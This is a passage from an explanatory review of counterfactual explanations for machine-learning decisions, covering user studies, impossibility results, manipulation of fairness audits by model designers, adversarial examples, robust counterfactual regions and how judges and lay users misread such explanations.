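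That survey measured what people found useful. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) also tested what they could do with an explanation. John-Mathews asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them credit, and split them into four groups of 100. The first group got no explanation. The second got counterfactuals for the two features an applicant could adjust, the loan's amount and duration. The third saw how important each feature was to a neural network's decision, and the fourth saw a simple points table for a different model that made the same decision.

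Each test had two questions and a maximum score of 2. When people had to say how to change their application, counterfactuals raised the average score from 0.49 with no explanation to 1.05. But when people had to predict how other facts, such as more past loan approvals, would affect the decision, counterfactuals lowered the average from 0.78 to 0.56. People shown counterfactuals still rated their ability to predict the algorithm higher than people given no explanation did (4.36 against 3.93 on a seven-point scale). People given the points table scored highest on both tests, averaging 1.36 and 1.22.

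The test of prediction was crude because it had only two questions, and both were about features that the counterfactuals had left out. But an overseer needs to know about those features too. John-Mathews suspects that the counterfactuals drew people's attention to the loan's amount and duration and away from everything else, and he warns that a company could use them this way to withhold information. An actionable counterfactual can therefore help an applicant reapply while leaving an overseer worse informed and more confident.

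Even for recourse, a general list of actionable features may not suit a particular person. Several works, including *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), propose letting the person set the limits. That paper cites evidence that counterfactuals which don't fit a user's needs can be less helpful than feature-based explanations. It also reports that users prefer personalised plans to generic ones, but advises caution because having a say can itself make people feel that a process is fairer.

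### Properties that cannot hold together

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove that some of these trade-offs are unavoidable. They define nine properties that an explanation method might have and identify seven combinations that no method can satisfy for every model and every case.

No method can combine success, novelty and strong validity. Success means the method always returns at least one explanation. Novelty means an explanation mentions only values that the case doesn't already have. Strong validity means every case with those values gets a different output from the original case, whatever its other facts are.

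A simple payment filter shows why novelty and strong validity clash. The filter stops a payment if it is foreign or online, but not if it is both, so it lets through a domestic payment made in person. It would have stopped that payment if it had been foreign, but "foreign" doesn't guarantee a stop, because the filter lets foreign online payments through. "Online" fails for the same reason, and changing both facts doesn't change the output. No explanation here has both novelty and strong validity, so a method that requires both returns nothing.

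Most methods keep success and guarantee only weak validity, which means that the new values change the output for this particular case. "An income of 47,500" is weakly valid for the lender's applicant but not strongly valid, because someone with the same income, two missed payments and two years at the address would score 1.5, and the lender would refuse them.

Another impossible combination matters to anyone who wants to learn a model's general rule. No method can give the same explanations to all cases with the same output (equivalence) while also satisfying success, novelty and a ban on empty explanations. For instance, some of the people the lender refuses already earn 47,500, so that figure can't be new for all of them.

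Amgoud and Cooper show that the properties distinguish five types of counterfactual. A necessary reason consists of facts whose absence would change the output, and a sufficient reason consists of facts whose presence would change it. Global reasons apply to every case with the same output, while local reasons apply to a single case.

| Type | What it establishes | Always available? |
|---|---|---|
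| Global necessary | Every case with this output has these facts | No |
| Local necessary | Changing these facts to any other values, and nothing else, alters this case's output | No |
| Global sufficient | No case with these facts gets this output | Yes |
| Local sufficient, "sceptical" | No case with these facts gets this output, and all of them are new to this case | No |
| Local sufficient, "credulous" | Giving this case these new facts alters its output | Yes |

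Nearly all existing methods produce the credulous type, which guarantees the least. Global sufficient reasons always exist, but only because a complete description of another case with a different output counts as one. Such a description could be as long as the model's list of features.

Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons suit people best when they exist, because one short statement covers every alternative value. They base this on psychologists' findings that people like brief explanations, but did not test it on users. A necessary reason can easily be missing, as their own example shows. A model recommends the beach on hot days. It recommends the mountain on mild days if a friend likes climbing, and on freezing days if she likes skiing. Otherwise, it recommends the cinema. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading. If she liked skiing, it would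 suggest the mountain, but if she liked climbing, it would still suggest the cinema. So "because she likes reading" is not a necessary reason, and neither is the temperature.

Actionability filters can also leave nothing to report, even with a method that would otherwise always find a counterfactual. If only a different age would have changed a decision, a method that is not allowed to alter age will return nothing. That result is useless to the applicant, but an overseer should want to know about it, because it means the decision depended on something the applicant could not change. A method that relaxes its filter without reporting it, to avoid an empty result, would hide this.

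### Better and worse outcomes

The designer of an explanation also has to choose which outcome to compare with the actual one. A model that sets interest rates could have set a lower rate or a higher one. Psychologists call thoughts about how things could have gone better upward counterfactuals, and thoughts about how they could have gone worse downward counterfactuals. After something bad happens, people mostly think of better outcomes.

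*For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) compared the two kinds in an online game with 161 players. Each player had a group of 20 aliens and fed them for 12 rounds, choosing up to six of each of five plants each round. A model then added or removed up to ten aliens. One plant made the group grow, but only when players chose up to five of it together with one or two of another plant. The players did not know this rule.

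After every second round, one group of players saw a choice that would have given a better result, and another saw a choice that would have given a worse one. A third group saw both, and the fourth saw only its own past choices. The researchers produced these counterfactuals with the usual search for a small change to the player's input.

Players who saw better choices did best. From round 4 they were significantly ahead of players who got no explanations, from round 7 they were ahead of those who saw only worse choices, and from round 8 they were ahead of those who saw both. Seeing both also helped, but more slowly, and put players ahead of those without explanations in the last five rounds. Players who saw only worse choices did no better than those who got no explanations.

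The evidence that the better-outcome group understood the model best is weaker. When asked which plants mattered, that group averaged 6.6 correct answers out of 10, the group that saw worse choices averaged 5.2, and players without explanations averaged 6.7. Many players without explanations were excluded from this comparison because they answered "I do not know", so those who remained may have been unusually confident and well informed. The groups hardly differed in how they rated the explanations.

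The game also rewarded players for growing the group, which is closer to seeking recourse than to overseeing a model. A better-outcome counterfactual showed them a choice they could copy immediately, while a worse-outcome one only showed them a choice to avoid. Kuhl and colleagues think explanations work best when they fit the task, and they note that mistakes in the game had only minor consequences for players. People may learn more from worse outcomes when they have more to lose. Kuhl and colleagues describe an experiment by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne in which people read explanations from an app about alcohol limits or chemical safety. People's later decisions agreed more with the app's predictions if the explanations had compared the outcome with a worse one, though Celar and Byrne had not set out to test this.

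Counterfactuals with worse outcomes are especially useful to overseers, who have to check favourable decisions too. Suppose the lender approves someone with an income of 40,000, no missed payments and two years at her address, which gives a score of 2.2. With one year less at the address, she would have scored 1.9 and the lender would have refused her. She is unlikely to ask why she got the loan, so an auditor who reads only the explanations that applicants request will probably miss this case. The stakes are higher for a system that clears patients to go home or machines to start, where the overseer needs to know which small change would have made a safe decision dangerous.

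### "If only" and "even if"

Some explanations use semifactuals, which are "even if" statements that the outcome would have been the same despite a change. The invented lender, for example, could truthfully tell its applicant that it would have refused her even if she had earned 45,000.

Psychologists have found that "if only" and "even if" counterfactuals affect people differently. "If only she had done something else" implies that her action made the difference, which invites blame, while "even if she had done something else" implies that it made none, which helps to excuse her. Whoever explains a mistake can therefore influence who gets blamed by choosing between the two forms.

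Imagine a hospital model that wrongly sends home a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model raises an alarm only if the patient has a fast heartbeat and a nurse has ticked a box for confusion. The patient's heart was racing, but the nurse had not ticked the box. Two statements about the model are true:

- If the nurse had ticked the box, the model would have raised the alarm.
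- Even if the nurse had recorded a much higher temperature, the model would have sent the patient home.

The first counterfactual takes the form people find most natural, and it blames the nurse. The second takes some blame off the nurse and also shows that a model meant to detect sepsis ignores fever, which is a serious fault. The model's maker has good reason to prefer the first, but an investigator needs the second at least as much as the first.

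Counterfactual explanations, by definition, change the input and leave the model as it is. Every "if only" is therefore about the patient, the nurse or the applicant, and never about the developers who left temperature out. Better wording can't remove this bias. Focusing on the input is reasonable when the model is sound and someone wants a different result from it. But when the mistake comes from the model, the most important "if only" is about how its developers built it.

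An "even if" explanation can also hide a fault. A company that wants to defend its model can pick a change that would have made no difference and suggest that nobody could have prevented the outcome, when the explanation shows only that this one change would not have helped.

### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer looking for bugs and a company helping doctors use its software both want explanations to be as informative as possible. A bank that must explain a refusal to someone who may sue has different interests. With more than 100 true counterfactuals available, it can pick a harmless one without lying.

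The bank chooses the model as well as which counterfactual to report. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the German loan data and generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant who got the same decision from both. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. On a breast cancer dataset, one model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while another with a similar error rate had none. So a company can influence which explanations are available by choosing between similarly accurate models.

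*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest company could go further and build a model that passes a fairness check it ought to fail. The check uses counterfactuals to compare how much members of two groups would have to change, on average, to get a favourable decision. If men could reverse a refusal with much smaller changes than women could, an auditor would suspect discrimination.

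Many methods look for a counterfactual by starting from the real case and improving it in small steps until no small step helps. The result may not be the best counterfactual available. It depends on where the search starts and on the shape of the model, which the company controls. Slack and colleagues trained models in which the search found changes of similar size for both groups when it started from people's real data. When the data of the favoured group was altered slightly, the same search found much smaller changes for that group. In one example, altering a man's age by half a year was enough.

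"Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated" tested four search methods, including DiCE and the one from Wachter and colleagues, on models trained to hide smaller changes from auditors. It used the German loan data and data about crime in American communities. In seven of the eight combinations of method and dataset, the hidden changes were between 1.8 and 4.5 times smaller than the ones an auditor would have found. In the eighth, they were 20 times smaller. The models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, so checking their accuracy would not have exposed the manipulation.

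The counterfactuals in these audits could be valid and still mislead, because the auditor took them to be close to minimal when much smaller changes would have worked. As a defence, Slack and colleagues started the search from a slightly random point, which reduced the hidden advantage to a factor of 1.2 in one test, although the model's accuracy dropped from 81 to 75 per cent. Limiting the search to fewer features also helped, as did using a smaller model. The attack assumes that the company knows which search method the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues did not test it on methods that search in other ways.

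Bordt and colleagues think auditors should not rely on a company's explanations at all. To check that an explanation is true, an auditor must be able to run the model on their own inputs, and an auditor who can do that can test for discrimination directly, without the explanations. This argument is persuasive for an auditor who has access to the model and a clear idea of what to test. It doesn't help applicants, who have no access, and it isn't an objection to developers using counterfactuals to find faults in their own models. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), which introduced the alien-feeding game, cites work by Jonathan Dodge and colleagues in which counterfactuals exposed biased models more clearly than other kinds of explanation. This is a good reason to keep using counterfactuals where nobody is trying to hide the bias.

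### Showing several, or letting the overseer choose

An obvious remedy is to report more than one counterfactual. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested this in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025). Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications an algorithm had rejected, and chose courses that would let the students reapply successfully as soon as possible. The participants could see when each course would run, but the algorithm did not have the timetable.

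In the first experiment, some counsellors got a single counterfactual and others got "reason codes", a list of the features that had counted most. Both groups got about the same number of students accepted, but when the recommended courses fitted badly with the timetable, the counterfactual led to later acceptances. Counsellors who had read a counterfactual mostly concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those with reason codes more often also thought about how quickly. In a later experiment, two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes, but the acceptances still came later when the courses fitted the timetable badly. People nevertheless liked reason codes least in every experiment.

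A second counterfactual helped, but people still tended to follow the routes the explanation laid out. An overseer could likewise examine only the features mentioned in a set of counterfactuals. A set also gives little protection against a dishonest provider who chooses which ones to include. If required to give three counterfactuals, the lender could offer three different combinations of income and missed payments.

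A rule that the overseer fixes in advance would be harder to evade. For example, the rule could require, for every feature in the model, either a counterfactual that changes only that feature or a statement that no such change would have altered the decision. The lender would then have to disclose the address. The list would be long for a model with hundreds of features, and it would miss any effect that appears only when two facts change together, as with the hiring model that would have accepted an applicant only if both her race and her sex were different.

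The overseer could also control the search. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested this in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026) with 64 people who were not experts in AI. All could generate new sets of counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group had fixed search settings, another had settings that varied at random, and the third chose which features to exclude and how much weight to give the others. The people with control excluded more features but understood the model no better than the other groups. They also found the task the most demanding and frustrating. People with fixed settings were the most likely to think they had understood the model.

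This is evidence against giving beginners a panel of settings, since they may have no theory about the model to test. An auditor with a theory, such as a suspicion that the model uses the address as a stand-in for nationality, can ask for a counterfactual that changes only the address. Choosing an input and running the model on it is also a more direct way to test such a theory than choosing the weights of a search.

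People already adjust their explanations to what their listeners need. Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I explain*, varied what a listener wanted to achieve and what actions the listener could take. Across twelve conditions, people tended to choose explanations that were true and pointed the listener to the most useful action. A person who knew that the auditor was looking for unfair stand-ins would presumably mention the address, even though it is neither exceptional nor easy to control. A system that always reported the missed payment would copy what people usually tell someone who wants to avoid a bad outcome, but it would not adapt to the listener as people do.

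## Choosing how large a change to show

After deciding which facts an explanation may change, a designer must decide how far to change them. The invented lender's search stops at three years at the address because that brings the refused applicant to exactly 2.0. The designer could instead compare her with a typical approved applicant, who might have an income of 60,000, no missed payments and eight years at one address.

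| | Refused applicant | Nearest approved | Typical approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Years at the address | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Score | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Scaled distance | 0 | 0.25 | 3.83 |

The distances use the same scales as before, so the typical applicant is 20/15 + 1/1 + 6/4 = 3.83 units away.

Both comparisons are valid counterfactuals, but they leave different impressions. The nearest one shows that one more year would have reversed the refusal, but it gives little idea of the lender's usual customers. The typical one shows what approval looks like, but it doesn't show how close she came. Any one of its three changes would have been enough, since an income of 60,000 would have brought her to 2.5, a clean payment record to 2.2, and eight years at the address to 3.5. Yet presenting them together suggests that she fell short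 in three ways and has to fix them all.

A minimal counterfactual can't mislead her in this way, because if she could undo one of its changes and still get the loan, the remaining changes would make a closer counterfactual, which the search should have found. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows what can go wrong when a method accepts a counterfactual that is only close to minimal. A woman's nearest counterfactual might leave her gender unchanged, while a slightly more distant one also makes her a man. The model ignores gender and approves both. If she sees only the more distant one, she will think that her gender counted against her, and an auditor would be misled in the same way.

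### Near, realistic or typical

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three aims that designers have pursued, mostly on intuition. Proximity means the altered input stays close to the original. Representativeness means it resembles real data. Prototypicality means it resembles a typical member of the new class, far from the decision boundary.

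Searching only for the closest counterfactual can produce impossible cases. Even after Wachter and colleagues ruled out impossible values for race, their search on the raw numbers produced counterfactuals that changed one law student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4.

Making a counterfactual realistic is also a different aim from making it typical. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives the example of a house that a model values at less than £500,000 until bedrooms are added. The altered house is fairly realistic, because only one feature has changed, but it is not typical of houses worth more than £500,000, because its floor area is still close to that of a cheaper house. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore consider this counterfactual hard to interpret and prefer one that changes the related features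 too. A homeowner might agree, but an overseer should want to see the first version, because it reveals that the model raises its valuation for extra bedrooms even when the house isn't large enough to fit them.

Researchers have no agreed way to settle such disputes. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for judging a counterfactual beyond checking that it is valid, and notes that even very similar methods can produce quite different counterfactuals. It proposes running several good methods, discarding any counterfactual that another beats on every criterion, and picking the remaining one whose scores are closest to ideal across all the criteria. This gives a reasonable compromise among criteria that the designer still has to choose.

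### How each aim enters the search

Wachter and colleagues' search minimises a sum of two terms:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula, except that f(x′) and y′ are now numbers, such as probabilities of repayment, instead of a yes or no. Squaring the gap between them penalises large misses much more than small ones. The weight λ sets how much reaching the target counts compared with staying close to the original input. The programmer starts with a low weight and raises it until the output is close enough to the target.

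The lender's score can stand in for the probability, with a target of 2.0. Leaving the applicant as she is costs 0.3² = 0.09 times the weight, while the extra year costs 0.25 in distance. The best answers at three weights are:

| Weight λ | Years at the address | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.700 |
| 10 | 2.86 | 1.958 |
| 100 | 2.99 | 1.996 |

At a weight of 1, the search changes nothing and misses the target, because the sum penalizes any change more than it penalizes the miss. At higher weights, the result approaches 2.0 but never reaches it, so a programmer who wants a valid counterfactual has to set the target slightly above the cut-off. This weighted sum is still a standard definition, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026).

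To make the result realistic, some methods add a penalty based on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on real data rebuilds familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The penalty is the squared difference between the altered input and its rebuilt version, so the search favors inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data.

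That penalty does not push the altered input towards the new class in particular. In an example from Van Looveren and Klaise, a search with the autoencoder term changed a handwritten 5 until the classifier labelled it a 3, but it still looked like a 5. They therefore added a prototype term, which averages the compressed versions of the nearest few examples that the model assigns to the new class and penalises the altered input for its squared distance from that average. With this term, the search turned the 5 into a recognisable 6.

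They compared the versions on 1,500 counterfactuals each, using one autoencoder trained only on the new digit and another trained only on the original. Their measure divides the first autoencoder's error by the second's, so a lower value means a better example of the new digit. The average was 1.56 with neither extra term, 1.36 with the autoencoder term and 1.16 with the prototype term. The prototype term also cut the average search time from 13 seconds to 3. But every average was above 1, so by this measure the altered digits still tended to resemble the original slightly more than the new one.

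The best average, 1.10, came from a version that dropped the prediction term. It moved the image towards the prototype and ran the classifier on each new image only to check whether the label had changed. This should worry an overseer, because such a counterfactual depends mainly on the data and can look convincing while revealing little about where the model's decision boundary lies.

Generative methods go further in the same direction. Revise, a method by Shalmali Joshi and others, uses a network that turns a short list of numbers into a complete image. It starts with the list for the original image and adjusts the numbers in small steps until the classifier changes its label. Each candidate should look like real data because the network generates it. But a small change to the numbers can alter the whole image, and the search sometimes fails to find a counterfactual, as it did for 22 per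 cent of handwritten digits in an earlier test that Delaney and colleagues cite.

### What people draw

Delaney and colleagues tested these methods against the counterfactuals that people make for themselves. They trained a classifier to label handwritten digits with 98.93 per cent accuracy and randomly chose 50 of the 107 test images it got wrong. Forty-two computer science students in Dublin saw each image, the program's label and the correct one, then used a simple drawing tool to add or erase pixels. The researchers asked half the students to make changes "to help the program correctly label the image", and the other half to make "the smallest possible changes needed". Another five students did the first version of the task with 30 misclassified sketches of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas.

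The researchers averaged people's edits of each image and compared the result with the output of four algorithms: Wachter and colleagues' search, a method that adds an autoencoder, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, and Revise. On the digits, people changed the images significantly more than the first three algorithms did. Revise made larger changes than people when measured by the sum of the changes to all pixels, and changes of about the same size when measured by straight-line distance. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the others, but larger ones than the algorithms built for that purpose.

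People also changed different things than the algorithms did. When the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people drew rotor blades on the helicopter. They drew the missing parts of an unfinished pizza, while the algorithms made small pixel changes that left it incomplete. People added pixels more often than they erased them, which fits an older psychological finding that people prefer to add something to an event when they imagine it differently.

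Two measures summarise how good the edited images were as examples of the correct class. The first is the classifier's average confidence when parts of it are randomly switched off. The second is the accuracy of a very simple classifier trained only on the edited images, as a percentage of its accuracy with computed prototypes.

| Source of the edits | Confidence, digits | Confidence, sketches | Value as examples, digits | Value as examples, sketches |
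|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42.7% | 41.3% |
| Distance and autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43.2% | 41.5% |
| Distance, autoencoder and prototype | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49.3% | 45.9% |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 45.8% | 49.4% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50.1% | 56.0% |

People's edits clearly did best on confidence, but only narrowly did best on the second measure for digits. On a third measure, which checks whether an image lies in a well-populated part of the data, Revise did better than people on both sets of images. People's edits were the most similar to computed prototypes, judged by how the classifier processes the images.

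The finding that people make larger edits is stronger than the finding that their edits are closer to prototypes, because the study averaged people's edits. The average of many edits can't be further from the original than the individual edits are on average, so averaging can only have made people's changes look smaller. But averaging also smooths out individual quirks, which may have made the result look more typical of its class than any one student's drawing.

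The samples were small, especially the group of five, and all the images were simple sketches or digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The task is a bigger limitation, because someone who wants to help a program recognise a 5 will sensibly draw a clear 5. They might answer differently if a colleague asked why the program had classified this 5 as a 3. The students also knew the right answer but not how the classifier worked, so their edits show what they think a 5 looks like. A developer who runs the classifier on such an edit learns that it can recognise a clear 5, but not which stroke caused the error.

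People who make large changes in their own counterfactuals do not necessarily learn more from being shown large ones. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested this with the alien-feeding game. One group of players saw the nearest better choice of plants, and another saw only better choices that appeared in the model's training data. The researchers expected the choices from the training data to help more, but among the 74 players they analysed, those who saw the nearest choices grew larger groups of aliens, with a significant lead in the last two of the 12 rounds.

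However, the players with the nearest choices did not understand the rule better. When asked which of the five plants mattered, they averaged 2.9 correct answers, compared with 3.2 for the other group and 2.5 for guessing. The two groups did not differ significantly, but only the group with realistic examples did significantly better than guessing. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a small change is easier to take in, and that newcomers to an invented world can't tell which examples are realistic. Doctors and loan officers often can, so the result may not apply to them. The experiment also tested real training examples, which need not be prototypes.

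### Changes that nobody can see

With photographs, the nearest counterfactual may look identical to the original. Computer security researchers call such an image an adversarial example, meaning an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Wachter and colleagues described the smallest change that fools an image classifier as "a counterfactual by a different name".

A change too small to see can affect a classifier more than a visible one. Suppose a classifier combines 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, adding some and subtracting the rest. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total increases it by 7.84, while turning a single pixel from black to white changes it by only 1. Yet the first change has a straight-line distance of 0.28 and the second a distance of 1, so a search that minimizes this distance will select the invisible change.

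Real classifiers are more complicated than a sum, and researchers disagree about why they are so easy to fool. Freiesleben's explanation is that there are vastly more possible images than any training set contains, and training images of different classes tend to be far apart. The nearest image that the classifier labels differently is therefore probably unlike anything in its training set, which makes that label unreliable. The problem is less common with loan data, which has far fewer features and simpler dependencies between them.

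Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally the same but differ in what their features mean to people. A reader can make sense of "one more year at the address" but not of a slightly brighter pixel. Freiesleben objects that an adversarial example has to fool the model. A perfect digit classifier would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because changing a 3 enough makes it a 9. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent.

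Freiesleben's distinction between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is useful to an overseer because each can reveal something different about a classifier. He imagines a postal service that uses a classifier to read handwritten digits. A visible counterfactual can show that the classifier relies on the lower-left stroke to tell a 6 from a 5, which is reassuring. An adversarial example can show that a few dots around a 0 make the classifier read it as a 5, a fault the postal service needs to fix. A method that steers every image towards a prototype would remove the dots, so the overseer would miss the fault. The invisible change is a poor explanation of which features the classifier relies on, but it is good evidence that the classifier doesn't recognize digits as people do.

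### A range instead of a point

The nearest counterfactual is also fragile advice. If the applicant stays for a third year but her income drops from 40,000 to 39,900, she will score 1.996 and be refused again. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a method that searches for a whole region of valid counterfactuals. For instance, an applicant might learn that she would get the loan with any salary between $50,000 and $54,200.

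The designer first chooses how much each feature may vary, which sets the size of a box. The method then looks for the nearest place to put the box so that the model approves every point inside it. Checking every point is impossible, so the method alternates between finding the nearest position that satisfies the checks so far and looking for the point in the box where the model's output is worst. If the model refuses that point, the method adds it to the checks and moves the box.

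For the invented lender, suppose the box extends 0.1 scaled units in each direction, which is 1,500 of income and 0.4 years. The missed payment does not change.

1. The nearest single counterfactual is an income of 40,000 and three years at the address, so the box starts there.
2. Its worst corner has an income of 38,500 and 2.6 years, which scores 1.54 − 0.5 + 0.78 = 1.82. The lender would refuse.
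3. The nearest position that also fixes this corner is centred on 3.6 years. The worst corner now has 3.2 years and scores 1.54 − 0.5 + 0.96 = 2.0, so the search stops.

The lender can now tell the applicant that it would have approved her with an income between 38,500 and 41,500 and between 3.2 and 4 years at the address. The centre of this box is 0.4 units from her, still much closer than the typical applicant at 3.83. The ranges give her some room for error, and the advice holds for every combination inside the box, even if the boundary bends back somewhere beyond it.

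The designer, not the model, sets the box's width, so a reader may wrongly suppose that five years would be too long. The box protects the applicant from small changes in her own circumstances, but Maragno and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee protection from changes to the model. If the lender retrains its model and the penalty for a missed payment rises from 0.5 to 0.7, even the centre of the box scores only 1.98.

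In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) explained predicted house prices with boxes that covered a tenth of each feature's range. People given these ranges estimated the true prices better than people given no explanation. The researchers connect ranges with the broad edits that Delaney and colleagues collected, since both are more general than a single point. The resemblance is only partial, because the students drew images well inside the new class, while the search places the box as close to the original as it can, so part of the box usually touches the boundary.

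### Matching the change to the reader

An applicant who plans to reapply needs to see a small change with some margin, which a range provides. If the lender shows her a change that is too small, the mistake is revealed when she makes the change and is refused again. The mistake is harder to detect when the change is too large, because she may wait six years for a loan she could have had after one, or never apply again. To find it, the lender would have to look for people who were close to approval and did not come back.

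The loan officer needs the nearest counterfactual because it shows which refusals were close enough to deserve a second look. An officer who compares refused applicants only with typical approved ones will find nearly every refusal obvious. A manager could check for this by seeing whether officers reconsider applicants who score 1.7 more often than those who score 0.

Auditors and developers need both the nearest counterfactual and the typical one, with the score and distance of each. The nearest exposes faults such as the overpriced bedrooms or the dots around the 0, and the typical one lets them check whether the model has learned a sensible idea of the class. They can check whether they have relied too much on one kind by predicting the model's decisions on new cases. An auditor who has seen only typical approved applicants will wrongly expect the lender to refuse someone with an income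 of 40,000, one missed payment and three years at the address. One who has seen only the nearest counterfactual may think that time at the address decides everything, and be surprised when the lender approves someone who moved in yesterday, earns 60,000 and has never missed a payment.

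## Preventing false inferences from a counterfactual

An auditor who reads that one more year at the address would have reversed the refusal may conclude that the address matters most to the lender's model. The explanation doesn't support that conclusion. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested how often people draw unsupported conclusions like this one. They showed 200 people in the UK several kinds of explanation for models that estimate the risk of a disease. One counterfactual gave the glucose level and body mass index at which the model would have predicted a low risk. Participants then judged claims as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation.

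Only 39 per cent of participants in the study recognised that the counterfactual gave no information about how important the two factors were, and 53 per cent correctly judged a claim about what it did state. Random guessing would give 33 per cent on either question. People did even worse at recognising what the three other kinds of explanation left out. Across all four kinds, people who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits, so they had little reason to ask for more information.

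### Predictors and causes

People often use counterfactuals to say what caused something, so they may mistake a statement about a model for a claim about causes in the world. Most models learn which facts tend to occur together. For example, a model can use a person's flat to predict their salary, because well-paid people can afford expensive flats. It can then be true that the model would have predicted a higher salary for a man if he had rented a penthouse, even though renting one wouldn't have raised his pay.

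*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments on this confusion, with 364 people in total. In the first, 93 people imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine facts about him: his education, whether he worked in the public or private sector, how long he slept, and whether he had a smart watch, an office plant, expensive haircuts, expensive clothes, several skiing trips a year or a penthouse. Some of these could plausibly raise a salary, some seem irrelevant, and some are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one.

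One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these facts and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each fact, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The researchers had made up these facts for the experiment. For each fact, people rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected employees with, say, an office plant to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom get one to raise his salary.

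Hearing about the AI system and its prediction made people expect plant owners and the like to earn more. It had no significant effect on what they recommended. Adding counterfactuals did not raise their expectations significantly further, but it made them more willing to recommend changes, such as telling Tom to buy a plant.

Recommendations measure beliefs about causes only indirectly, since a person might suggest a plant simply because it is cheap and harmless. But that reason was available to all three groups, and people were assigned to them at random. Recommendations to change education or sector did not differ significantly between the groups, probably because people who saw no explanations already recommended those changes strongly.

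The effect was small, so Tešić and Hahn recruited 271 people for the second experiment. Half of each group also read a note. For people who saw counterfactuals, it warned that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. The note lowered their willingness to recommend changes to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. In this experiment, however, the prediction alone had also made people more willing to recommend changes than those who heard nothing about AI, and a similar note for the prediction group had no significant effect. The warning seems to have removed only the additional effect of the counterfactuals, leaving the effect of the prediction in place.

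Tom might waste money on a plant. A loan applicant is in a different position because she wants the model's approval, which she will get if the right input changes, whether or not the change makes her more likely to repay. An auditor would make a more serious mistake by taking the address counterfactual to mean that staying at one address makes people repay their loans. The lender's rule would then look sound, and the auditor might never check whether the address is a stand-in for nationality.

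### Hypothetical changes and real defendants

Readers can also mistake a counterfactual for a fact about the person they are judging. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, saw this happen with eight sitting US state judges whose districts use the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses the age, current charge and criminal record of defendants awaiting trial to give separate scores for the risk of a new arrest and the risk of missing a court date. Local officials agree on a table that converts the scores into a recommendation, such as release with monthly phone calls.

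The judges thought aloud over video calls while deciding cases adapted from real ones in Iowa. After deciding each case, they saw single changes to the defendant's profile that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient. The researchers hoped these changes would show judges how sensitive the tool was. For instance, a judge who learned that a recommendation depended on whether the defendant was 22 or 23 could discount it if that difference seemed unimportant.

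All eight judges at first took the counterfactual changes as real. When a counterfactual showed one missed court date instead of two, one judge asked if that was now the record. The same judge asked what crime an imaginary pending charge was for. Another judge saw two lists of changes, one leading to stricter recommendations and one to more lenient ones, and asked which described the defendant. Yacoby and colleagues warn that a judge who detained someone over a conviction that existed only in an explanation would probably violate that person's right to due process.

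When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges disregarded them and kept their original decisions. One judge asked the question that became the study's title. Another felt "more firmly convinced I was right".

Extra coaching made little difference. The first four judges had a short tutorial and some comprehension questions. The other four also had a live presentation on what counterfactuals are and how a judge might use them, and nearly all of them could then explain the idea. When they came to the cases, they still took the counterfactual changes as real, and after being corrected, they still ignored those changes.

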